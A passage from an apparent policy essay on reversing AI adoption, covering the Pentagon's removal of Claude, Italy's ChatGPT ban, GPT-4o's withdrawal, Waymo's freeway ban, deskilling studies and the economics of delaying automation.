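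On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", 220 days after the order of 27 February and about five weeks after the original deadline. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline, also cited several people familiar with the matter, who said the department had still been using Claude the week before for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also said Claude was part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account.

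Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have switched Maven's main functions to another model while some units kept older workflows that still used Claude. The 90% figure also depends on what Michael was counting. If nine out of ten systems had moved but the tenth handled half of all requests, half of the use would have remained. Michael had an interest in reporting success, and some of the BBC's sources may have preferred Claude. Nobody outside the department can easily check, since the systems are classified.

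Even by the official account, the Pentagon took seven months to change supplier, despite having a presidential order and rival companies eager to take over. On the night of the order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the classified networks, but the Pentagon still had to get a replacement approved and working, and had to do much of that after it had decided to remove Claude. Michael later said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, expected "minimal impacts" from the order because no part of its work depended on one supplier, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lockheed made that prediction in the first week, but it fits Michael's view.

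The seven months don't measure how long the technical work takes. The department was fighting a war, some staff were deliberately slow, and nobody had much reason to finish before the deadline. But the department finished well within Saunders's estimate, perhaps because senior officials hurried the reviews.

The case also provides little evidence about giving work back to people, because the Pentagon mostly gave it to other AI systems. The tasks that moved to Excel are an exception, but Reuters did not report how many there were or how much longer they took. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. Returning all of Claude's work to human analysts would have forced commanders to find many more analysts or accept far fewer targets in the middle of a war.

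### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy briefly made people work without an AI system. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in the country. The authority lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban let economists compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries, using the public record of their work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

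*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology: Evidence from Italy's ChatGPT Ban* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a study of more than 8,000 users, reports the best-known result, that output fell by half. Output here means the chance that a programmer affiliated with an organisation would publish a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. The drop lasted two working days, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

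Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with another, using data on over 36,000 users. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output in the first four working days of the ban, though users resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. ChatGPT may have been giving them code with errors they couldn't recognise, or it may have distracted them.

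Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban and then returned to normal. The average Italian user made about six contributions a week, so the loss was roughly one and a half contributions per user over the four-week ban. The newest users produced 15.2% less, and their output had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT came back, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

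The two later papers disagree about whether beginners did better or worse. The lengths of the studies may explain some of this, since a programmer who manages well for four days may get stuck in the third week. But Bonabi and colleagues found a fall in total output in the first week, so timing can't be the whole explanation. The measures also differed, since Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they produced. And the "less experienced" group was the newer half of accounts in one paper and the newest quarter in the other.

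Neither paper found anything close to a collapse. This is unsurprising because ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so every programmer who used it had recently worked without it. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool made for writing code, also remained available, though Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many people had switched to it. Others got round the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise in searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide a user's location.

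Italy's ban on ChatGPT therefore tested the return of work to people, but when this was easiest. Hardly anyone had had time to forget how to program, and no employer had reorganised on the assumption that ChatGPT would always be available. The ban also removed one product from individual users, many of them volunteers working on free software. A bank that had dismissed half its programmers would have had much more difficulty during the ban.

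### GPT-4o and its users

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, the standard model since May 2024, without a transition period (Willison 2025). After an outcry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it returned within days (Willison 2025).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One user who ran a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, and some described the model as a friend. Posts complaining about losing the power to choose were more likely to mention users' rights, which suggests that people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the new model. The posts came from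 only 381 accounts, all posting in English with the protest's hashtag, so they can't show how most users felt.

OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, in 2026, succeeded. On 29 January it announced that the model would be removed on 13 February, and said it had restored the model earlier partly because some users needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on any given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That share may understate demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Business and education customers could keep using it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

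This was an even milder change than switching suppliers, because only the model changed. OpenAI's quick reversal showed that the technical work was trivial. The difficulty came from users who had learned how the old model behaved or grown fond of it. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that users don't necessarily see a newer version as a replacement for an older one. Some users kept protesting after the final withdrawal, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision a second time.

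The first protest succeeded when restoring the old model cost the company little and the people who wanted it were paying customers. An institution that tried to give work back to people could meet similar resistance from staff or members of the public who prefer the AI. For example, a clinic that replaced its chatbot with nurses would have to consider patients who had confided in the chatbot for years.

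### Waymo and the freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has shown that a regulator can withdraw part of an automated service within a week of an incident. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

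The California DMV banned Waymo's taxis from freeways by changing the company's permit. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas. Its taxis continued to run on ordinary streets, where they provide over half a million trips a week. Rules the DMV had adopted in April allowed it to restrict part of a driverless service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Without those rules, officials might have hesitated longer, since a complete ban would have affected many more passengers.

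On the freeways, the DMV stopped the automated driving altogether, and people could take over at once. A passenger in a hurry could drive or book a taxi with a human driver. Nobody was stranded, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that keeping to ordinary streets could make Waymo's trips longer and change how its prices compare with those of Uber and Lyft. Waymo had been carrying passengers on California's freeways for only a year, and millions of people in the state still know how to drive on them. The same order would be far harder to carry out in a state where most people had given up driving.

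Deciding when the cars should return has proved harder. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then recalled its whole fleet of nearly 3,900 cars and changed their software. It resumed the rides in July, but by November its cars were driving into construction zones again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo gives the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards. The ban therefore makes automation conditional, and Waymo has a strong incentive to meet the condition.

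### Questions to ask before a removal

Before an institution sets a deadline for removing an AI system, it needs to know everywhere the system is used, and a list of licences is not enough. At the Pentagon, Claude was also in contractors' work, in Palantir's software and in agents that individual staff had built. An office that records every use at the start can check the same list at the end. Such a list would have made it easier to settle whether Claude had really left Maven. The institution also has to decide what counts as removal, because software that the AI system wrote keeps running after the system is gone, and staff may find it hard to repair if nobody ever fully understood it.

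The institution then has to decide whether another AI system or people will take over each task, or whether to drop it, since some tasks may not be worth continuing. For the rest, it needs to know how much work the replacement can handle on the first day. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans a week for a hospital whose radiologists could read only 600. If the hospital switches the system off and has nothing else ready, 400 scans a week go unread, and the backlog reaches 10,400 after six months.

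How long such a gap lasts often depends on who must certify the replacement. If the hospital has six months to remove its system but the regulator needs twelve to approve another, the gap will last six months. The hospital could ask for an exemption, send scans elsewhere or order fewer of them. It could have prevented the gap by getting a second system approved while the first was still working, which is roughly what Michael wished the Pentagon had done. Giving the work to people doesn't avoid certification either, because radiologists need licences and take years to train, so the hospital should find out how many it could hire before it promises to return the work to them.

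Finally, some people will resist the removal, and the right response depends on their reasons. A developer at the Pentagon who had spent months building agents with Claude was likely to lose that work, and a manager could reduce the loss by allowing time to rebuild it. An agency head who expects a court or the next government to cancel the order may wait, so a deadline needs interim checks. Other people resist because the replacement is worse, and they may be the first to know. If radiologists say that a new system misses small tumours, the hospital should test the claim before treating their objection as reluctance to change.

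## Testing whether people could still do the work

A hospital that removes an AI system can return its scans to radiologists only if it still has people who can read them. It could have lost that ability in three ways. Its experienced radiologists may be out of practice because AI has done most of the reading. It may not have trained new ones to replace those who retired. Or it may have thrown out the viewing stations, rotas and written procedures that radiologists need.

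These losses take different lengths of time to repair. A radiologist who is out of practice might need a few weeks to recover, while a new one needs years of training. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) similarly distinguishes skills that fade through disuse from skills that vanish with the jobs in which people learned them, and gives many craft skills in manufacturing as an example of the second kind. Replacing equipment may take only money, unless nobody remembers how the old procedures worked.

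### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after working with AI comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

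Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

But other things changed besides AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more hurried or the patients different. Even with AI switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with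 doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a change in workload or patients would also produce this pattern. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

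Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off once AI is gone, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. That fits Budzyń and colleagues' explanation of their own result, that doctors who often have AI become less focused without it. Attention should come back faster than a forgotten skill. But the Norwegian trial was small, and its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

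*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year Japanese study, reports no decline in doctors' detection rates without AI, and improvement among those who were already good at detection. The study covered one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, adenoma counts are a poor measure of the skill that matters most.

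Together, these studies give only weak evidence that AI quickly ruins experts' skills. They are less reassuring about full automation, because the doctors kept handling the instrument and watching the screen, whereas a radiologist whose hospital had automated the whole job might not look at a scan for ten years.

### Programmers learning a new tool

The evidence about beginners is somewhat stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

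The group with AI scored about four points lower out of 27 than the group without it. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

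Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have been better or keener programmers. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a year later.

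Studies of larger groups found a similar pattern, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed signs of AI tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The study's explanation for the exception is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more effectively and screen out those who use it to avoid practising.

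In medicine, at least one small study points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. Records of AI use also can't show how much people are learning overall. A log may show an expert using AI productively, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that it can't show whether a beginner is becoming an expert. The paper adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

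### Deciding not to learn

People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it, like the students who avoid accountancy because they expect AI to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Employers can add to this disinvestment by spending less on training.

American computer science departments may be an early example. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students in autumn 2026. Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate programmes have lost 18.4% of their students over two years, and graduate programmes 27.1%.

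AI is probably part of the reason, but the figures don't show how large a part. They are preliminary, and Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (2026) says they come from 46% of the institutions that report to the centre. They also don't yet count foreign students separately, whose numbers have fallen under tighter visa policies. New foreign enrolment across all subjects fell by 17% in autumn 2025, which could explain much of the loss in graduate programmes.

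Some students have also moved to related subjects. Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering* quotes a report that data science and data analytics had over 35,000 students in 2025, up from a few hundred in 2020. Computer science enrolment had also fallen in the late 1980s and after the dot-com crash, and it recovered both times, according to Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*.

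Even students who left computer science because of AI may have been reacting to the current job market rather than to what they expected AI to do later. Recent computer science graduates had an unemployment rate of 7% in 2024, so a student could reasonably avoid the subject without any view about the future of AI. Researchers would need to ask students why they chose their courses to tell the two motives apart.

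The number of new programmers won't fall as soon as fewer students start training. CRA, an association of computing departments, found that the number of new computer science majors fell by 12.9% in 2025, while bachelor's degrees awarded rose by 12.8% to a record. Those graduates had enrolled years earlier. An official who watched only the number of graduates would therefore learn about a collapse in training several years late.

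*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study that included tax advisers, found that firms became more likely to plan training in digital skills and AI after revising their beliefs about automation. This is evidence that employers aren't generally withdrawing from training. But an adviser who has learned to run tax software may still be unable to prepare a complicated return without it.

### Rebuilding a profession of 1,000

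Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists in some essential job, and 5% of them leave each year. It stops training new ones because AI does the work. After ten years, about 600 are left. The government then decides to return the work to people and opens training places at once, but training takes six years.

| Years after the decision | Specialists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 599 |
| 6 | 440 |
| 7 | 518 |
| 10 | 729 |
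| 15 | 1,017 |

The number of specialists keeps falling for six years after the decision, because people continue to leave before any new ones qualify. From the seventh year, 100 new specialists join each year, and the total passes 1,000 about fifteen years after the decision.

Before automation, the country needed only 50 recruits a year to replace those who left, so this plan trains people at twice the old rate. At the old rate, the country would have only about 840 specialists even after thirty years.

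The example optimistically assumes that the remaining specialists are still good at the job, that they don't leave faster as they age, and that the country has enough teachers. By the end of the sixth year there would be 600 trainees and only 440 specialists, who would have to teach them while doing whatever work AI no longer did. The example also depends on 100 people a year spending six years learning a job that a later government might give back to AI.

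The government could speed things up in several ways.

| Change to the plan | Years until there are 1,000 specialists |
|---|---|
| No change | 15 |
| Only 2% leave each year after the decision | 12 |
| Training takes three years | 11 |
| 200 people qualify each year | 10 |
| Training takes three years and 200 qualify each year | 6 |

It could also have kept training 20 people a year throughout. The number would then never have fallen below about 660, and recovery would have taken twelve years. This would also have kept some specialists teaching.

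AI tutors might shorten training and allow more people to be trained at once, because they can explain things to any number of students and give them simulated cases to practise on. They would help less where trainees need a set number of supervised hours or work with real patients. Nursing students, for example, need hospital placements, which AI tutors wouldn't create. According to a Fortune (2026) report on Goldman Sachs research, engineering courses take four to five years to supply workers, and nursing programmes are short of capacity.

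### Skills worth keeping

People have lost many skills without regretting it. Few offices would want their shorthand typists back, and a country that tried to preserve every skill would waste a lot of effort. If AI keeps working and people are content with it, they may not regret losing most of the skills it replaces.

Capable AI could also help people relearn lost skills. It could record how the last experts work, write textbooks and teach the first new students after those experts have gone. That would weaken the argument that a skill becomes unrecoverable once nobody has it. But how far people could rely on AI teaching depends on why they want the work back. A country that is giving up AI because it is too expensive, or because it wants people to have jobs, can still use it as a teacher, while one that no longer trusts its AI would need another way to check the lessons.

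This makes the ability to check AI's work one of the most important skills to keep, since people need it to notice that something has gone wrong and to learn safely from AI afterwards. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in this kind of skill. Another priority is the ability to keep essential services running, such as electricity, water, payments and emergency medicine, because people would suffer within hours or days if they failed. It would be sensible to put first the skills that a country would miss soonest and take longest to rebuild. A power grid controller's skills would rank well above an advertising copywriter's.

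Keeping people in practice has a downside, which grows as AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models the choice for a firm whose worker is less accurate than its AI. Letting the worker do the task builds skill but lowers the quality of the output. Suppose AI finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a radiologist finds 90. If the radiologist read a tenth of the scans alone, the hospital would miss one extra tumour in every 200. It could avoid this by having the radiologist read each of those scans first and then showing the AI's answer, so that patients benefit from both, though it would still have to pay for the radiologist's time.

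Written procedures and spare equipment are cheaper to keep than skilled people, but they go out of date. A benefits office might have a manual for assessing claims by hand but store its records in a form that only its AI system can search. The manual might also refer to tax rules that changed five years ago. The colonoscopy studies can't detect this kind of loss, because every doctor in them still had a working endoscope and a procedure room.

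### Switching the system off for a day

The most direct way to test whether people could still do the work is to have them do it without the AI's help. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses AI to check 1,200 prescriptions a day. For one day, its 20 pharmacists check them by hand. The AI keeps running out of their sight, and a supervisor compares its answers with theirs before any medicine leaves the building. This protects patients and lets the hospital measure the pharmacists' error rate as well as how many prescriptions they checked.

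The pharmacists get through 500 prescriptions, the most urgent ones first, and the AI clears the other 700 overnight. The hospital might reasonably call this a success, but if the AI failed for two weeks, the backlog would reach 9,800, and many prescriptions that could wait a day would by then be urgent.

The total can also be misleading if some pharmacists did much more of the work than others. Suppose eight of them learned the job before the AI arrived and check 40 prescriptions each, while the other twelve manage only 15 each. Once the eight retire and people trained like the other twelve replace them, the pharmacy will manage 300 a day instead of 500. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, which warned that automated systems watched over by former manual operators may be "riding on their skills, which later generations of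 operators cannot be expected to have". To find out how far this is true, the hospital could run a drill with only the pharmacists it hired after the AI arrived.

Some staff may use AI anyway. In an early pilot of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people told to work without AI had used it, and about 25% still did after a clearer warning. A pharmacist with a phone could do the same, so a supervisor has to watch for it. Managers can also make a drill too easy by announcing it weeks ahead, choosing a quiet day or calling in extra staff.

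A drill in one building also depends on everything outside it still working. The pharmacy may rely on a wholesaler whose warehouse runs on the same AI system, and on doctors who use it to write prescriptions. If the system failed everywhere at once, the pharmacists might have no prescriptions or drugs to check. Testing for that would take a joint drill by the hospital, its doctors and its suppliers, which would cost more and could disrupt care for patients who had no say in it.

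A one-day test can also understate people's ability. Pharmacists who are slow on the first morning may be much faster by the second week, especially if they once did the job every day. To check, the hospital could take one ward off the system for a month and record how many prescriptions the pharmacists checked each day. If the number was still rising at the end, they were mostly out of practice. If it levelled off far below what the ward needed, the hospital would have to train or hire more people before it could do without the AI.

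## Deciding how early to act, and with what safeguards

A drill in which a hospital switches off its AI can show how badly it would manage without it, but only once the hospital relies on AI. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the same difficulty for technology in general in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can control a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

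People can also lose only some parts of their control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, divides control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government could keep full legal authority over its hospitals for decades after losing the doctors it would need to exercise that authority.

Acting early means giving up benefits to prevent harms that may never come. Economists have a way of working out when that is worthwhile.

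### What waiting is worth

When an action is irreversible and waiting will bring more knowledge, waiting has an extra value that economists call option value or quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the basic idea in 1974. The usual example is a tract of wild land. Building on it is permanent, but an owner who leaves it alone can still build later, after learning more. According to the OECD, quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn more.

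Suppose a country is deciding whether to automate its public services. Automation yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that it turns out to be harmful and yields −60 in the second.

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Run a reversible trial at one-tenth scale, and learn the truth | 1 | 8 | 9 |
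| Adopt now, and undo it free of charge if it is harmful | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A country that adopts now has an 80% chance of gaining 10 in the second period and a 20% chance of losing 60, for an average of −4. A country that waits gives up the first 10, but it adopts later only if it has learned that automation is safe. The free reversal assumes that the country learns whether automation is safe in time to withdraw before the harm. If the country learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same expected loss in the second period and doesn't adopt, so it would have done better to adopt at the start.

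Waiting is only slightly better here. It means a certain loss of 10, but it avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 60, which is an expected loss of 12. If the chance of harm were below one in six, adopting at once would be better, so two experts who put the chance at 15% and 20% would give opposite advice even though their estimates are close.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule:

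option value = E[max(adopt, don't adopt)] − max(E[adopt], E[don't adopt])

E is the expected value in the second period. The first term is 8, because the country adopts only if automation is safe. The second term is 0, because adopting without the information would lose 4 on average, so the country would not adopt. The information is therefore worth 8 to a country that has already decided to wait. Analysts who use a single average forecast leave this value out, and Fisher admits to having done so.

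The right to wait is worth only 2, less than the information, because without that right the country would adopt now and expect 6. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but they differ here because a country that could not learn by waiting would adopt at once.

Most real reversals would be possible, but at some cost. If undoing automation costs C, adopting now is worth 18 − 0.2C, which is more than the value of waiting if C is below 50. Fallback capacity can therefore partly replace waiting. If trained staff and a tested plan cut the cost of reversal from 60 to 30, adopting now would be worth 12 instead of 6. Even if they cost 1 in each period, the country could expect 10, which is more than it could expect from either waiting or the trial.

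The trial's value depends on how reliably it detects a harmful system. If it did so only half the time, it would be worth 3, and the country would do better to adopt at once. The trial is the better choice only if it detects harm at least three times in four.

Small trials are also a poor way to find the harms that matter most for irreversibility. If one hospital automates and things go wrong, it can hire radiologists from other hospitals, but only if those hospitals haven't automated too. A state that automates a tenth of its offices still needs its taxpayers and police officers, so a trial of that size can't show what would happen if it no longer needed them.

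Companies' own pilots may help even less. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI at once, wait, or pay for a limited pilot. The pilot can be worth its cost because the firm learns how to use AI effectively before committing to it, but the firm may learn nothing about harm to anyone else.

### A model of slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster that would damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

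In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and to add the others slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. The model's formula implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the first case and about 9 in the second, partly because the new technology starts out no better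 than the old one.

A better technology can take longer to spread, for two reasons. First, a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Second, when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay now matters less. But if the possible damage in a sector is smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more widely.

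Without regulation, firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a different rate for each sector. A single rate would slow adoption everywhere without changing the order in which sectors adopt it. The government could instead ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the others free to use it.

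The figures of 40 and 60 years are not recommendations. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the right values for their parameters are hugely uncertain. Their model also requires the technology to improve more slowly than people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example, so it doesn't apply to an economy that grows by 30% a year. In the model, the technology improves whether or not anyone uses it, so a late adopter loses some years of output but then starts with the same technology as everyone else. In reality, a long delay would deprive AI companies of revenue and probably slow the technology's progress.

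The model also assumes that everyone would notice a disaster, so the absence of one counts as evidence of safety. But gradual disempowerment might happen without any such event. If people were slowly losing the skills and reliable information they needed to recognise it, forty years without a noticeable disaster would be much weaker evidence that they were safe.

### Harms that appear only in use

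Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed no matter how little they use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if harms show up only in real use.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 30 in each. A government that could not find out whether the AI does damage would refuse it, because it would expect to lose 2 in each period. If one period of full use would show whether it does, and the government could then withdraw it, the government would lose 2 on average in the first period and have a 60% chance of gaining 10 in the second, for an expected total of 4. It should adopt the AI even though it expects to lose at first.

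In Gans's model, the need to learn about AI's effects favours faster adoption when adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, the best pace depends on the government's prior beliefs. An optimistic government should hold back part of the rollout in case AI proves more harmful than expected. A pessimistic one, which would otherwise never adopt AI, may have reason to use a little of it to learn how harmful it is.

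Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Laboratory tests can measure how often a system misreads a scan, but they can't easily show how doctors will behave after using the system for ten years. Gans thinks such tests are least useful where AI changes how people act. Most of the ways automation could become irreversible involve such changes, since lost skills, dependence and lobbying all come from widespread use. A country that held back might therefore learn little about them. It could learn more by completely automating a few services in one region for ten years while keeping human staff elsewhere, although that region could still borrow staff from the others if it got into trouble.

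### The costs of delay

A country that postpones automating an office loses some years of savings, which it may be able to recover later, but it can't recover lives lost to a delay. If a medicine that would save 10,000 people a year arrives three years late, 30,000 people die who could have been saved. But a country can keep AI out of its courts and police without delaying drug research. A general slowdown would delay drug research too, so people who want to hold back AI should specify which uses they mean.

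Lost income can also be large. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 3.8% a year, the economy after ten years would be about a fifth larger than without AI. Losing that income would hurt a poor country more than a rich one, because the poor country might have spent it on clinics and clean water.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence while their rivals do not, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

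*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar problem in AI development, using judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. In its scenario, the leading lab needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A rival could catch up in about a year, so the lab can take at most 30 months. To meet a regulator's limit on monthly risk, the lab must do enough safety research to halve the danger almost six times, which takes about 17 months even if it devotes all its computing power to safety.

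If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits. A plan that puts safety research first can reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if the research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get nothing for the first two.

### When waiting is wise

Someone who wants a country to hold back a use of AI must show that the possible harm is large compared with the benefits lost in the meantime, and that the harm would be hard to undo. They must also show that waiting would produce either information that the country can get without full use or protections that it would not otherwise build. If a country paused the automation of its courts for five years but did no research and trained no judges, it would face the same choice at the end.

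The country must also still have a choice by then. If its rivals' progress would force it to adopt AI anyway, waiting only postpones the harm. Those who would rather adopt now and respond later, as Davidson suggests for gradual disempowerment, also need to show that people will still be able to act once the harm is clear.

How long to wait before adopting AI will differ from one use to another. An office can easily stop using AI to summarise reports, so it has little reason to wait. The case for waiting is strong with armed police drones, because citizens would find it very hard to take them away from a government that no longer needed police officers, and would lose comparatively little by going without the drones. Using AI to read hospital scans falls in between, because the benefits may be large and reversing the decision stays practical as long as the country keeps training radiologists.

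### Jobs reserved for people

Countries that adopt AI can still try to protect their ability to change course. The blogger jesswhittles suggests in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* asking which jobs, perhaps in politics, the economy and infrastructure, people should keep so that humanity as a whole retains power. This differs from keeping jobs to protect workers' incomes. For example, a country might let AI take over a million call-centre jobs but reserve 5,000 jobs in its electricity control rooms, because the people who run the grid can refuse to operate it.

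A law could reserve certain jobs for licensed people. A union could instead negotiate a contract that forbids the employer to replace certain staff with AI. The contract needs no parliamentary majority, but it binds only the employers who sign it, and it expires. If union members could stop production in 2027 but not in 2032, a five-year contract signed in 2027 would expire when they could no longer force the employer to renew it.

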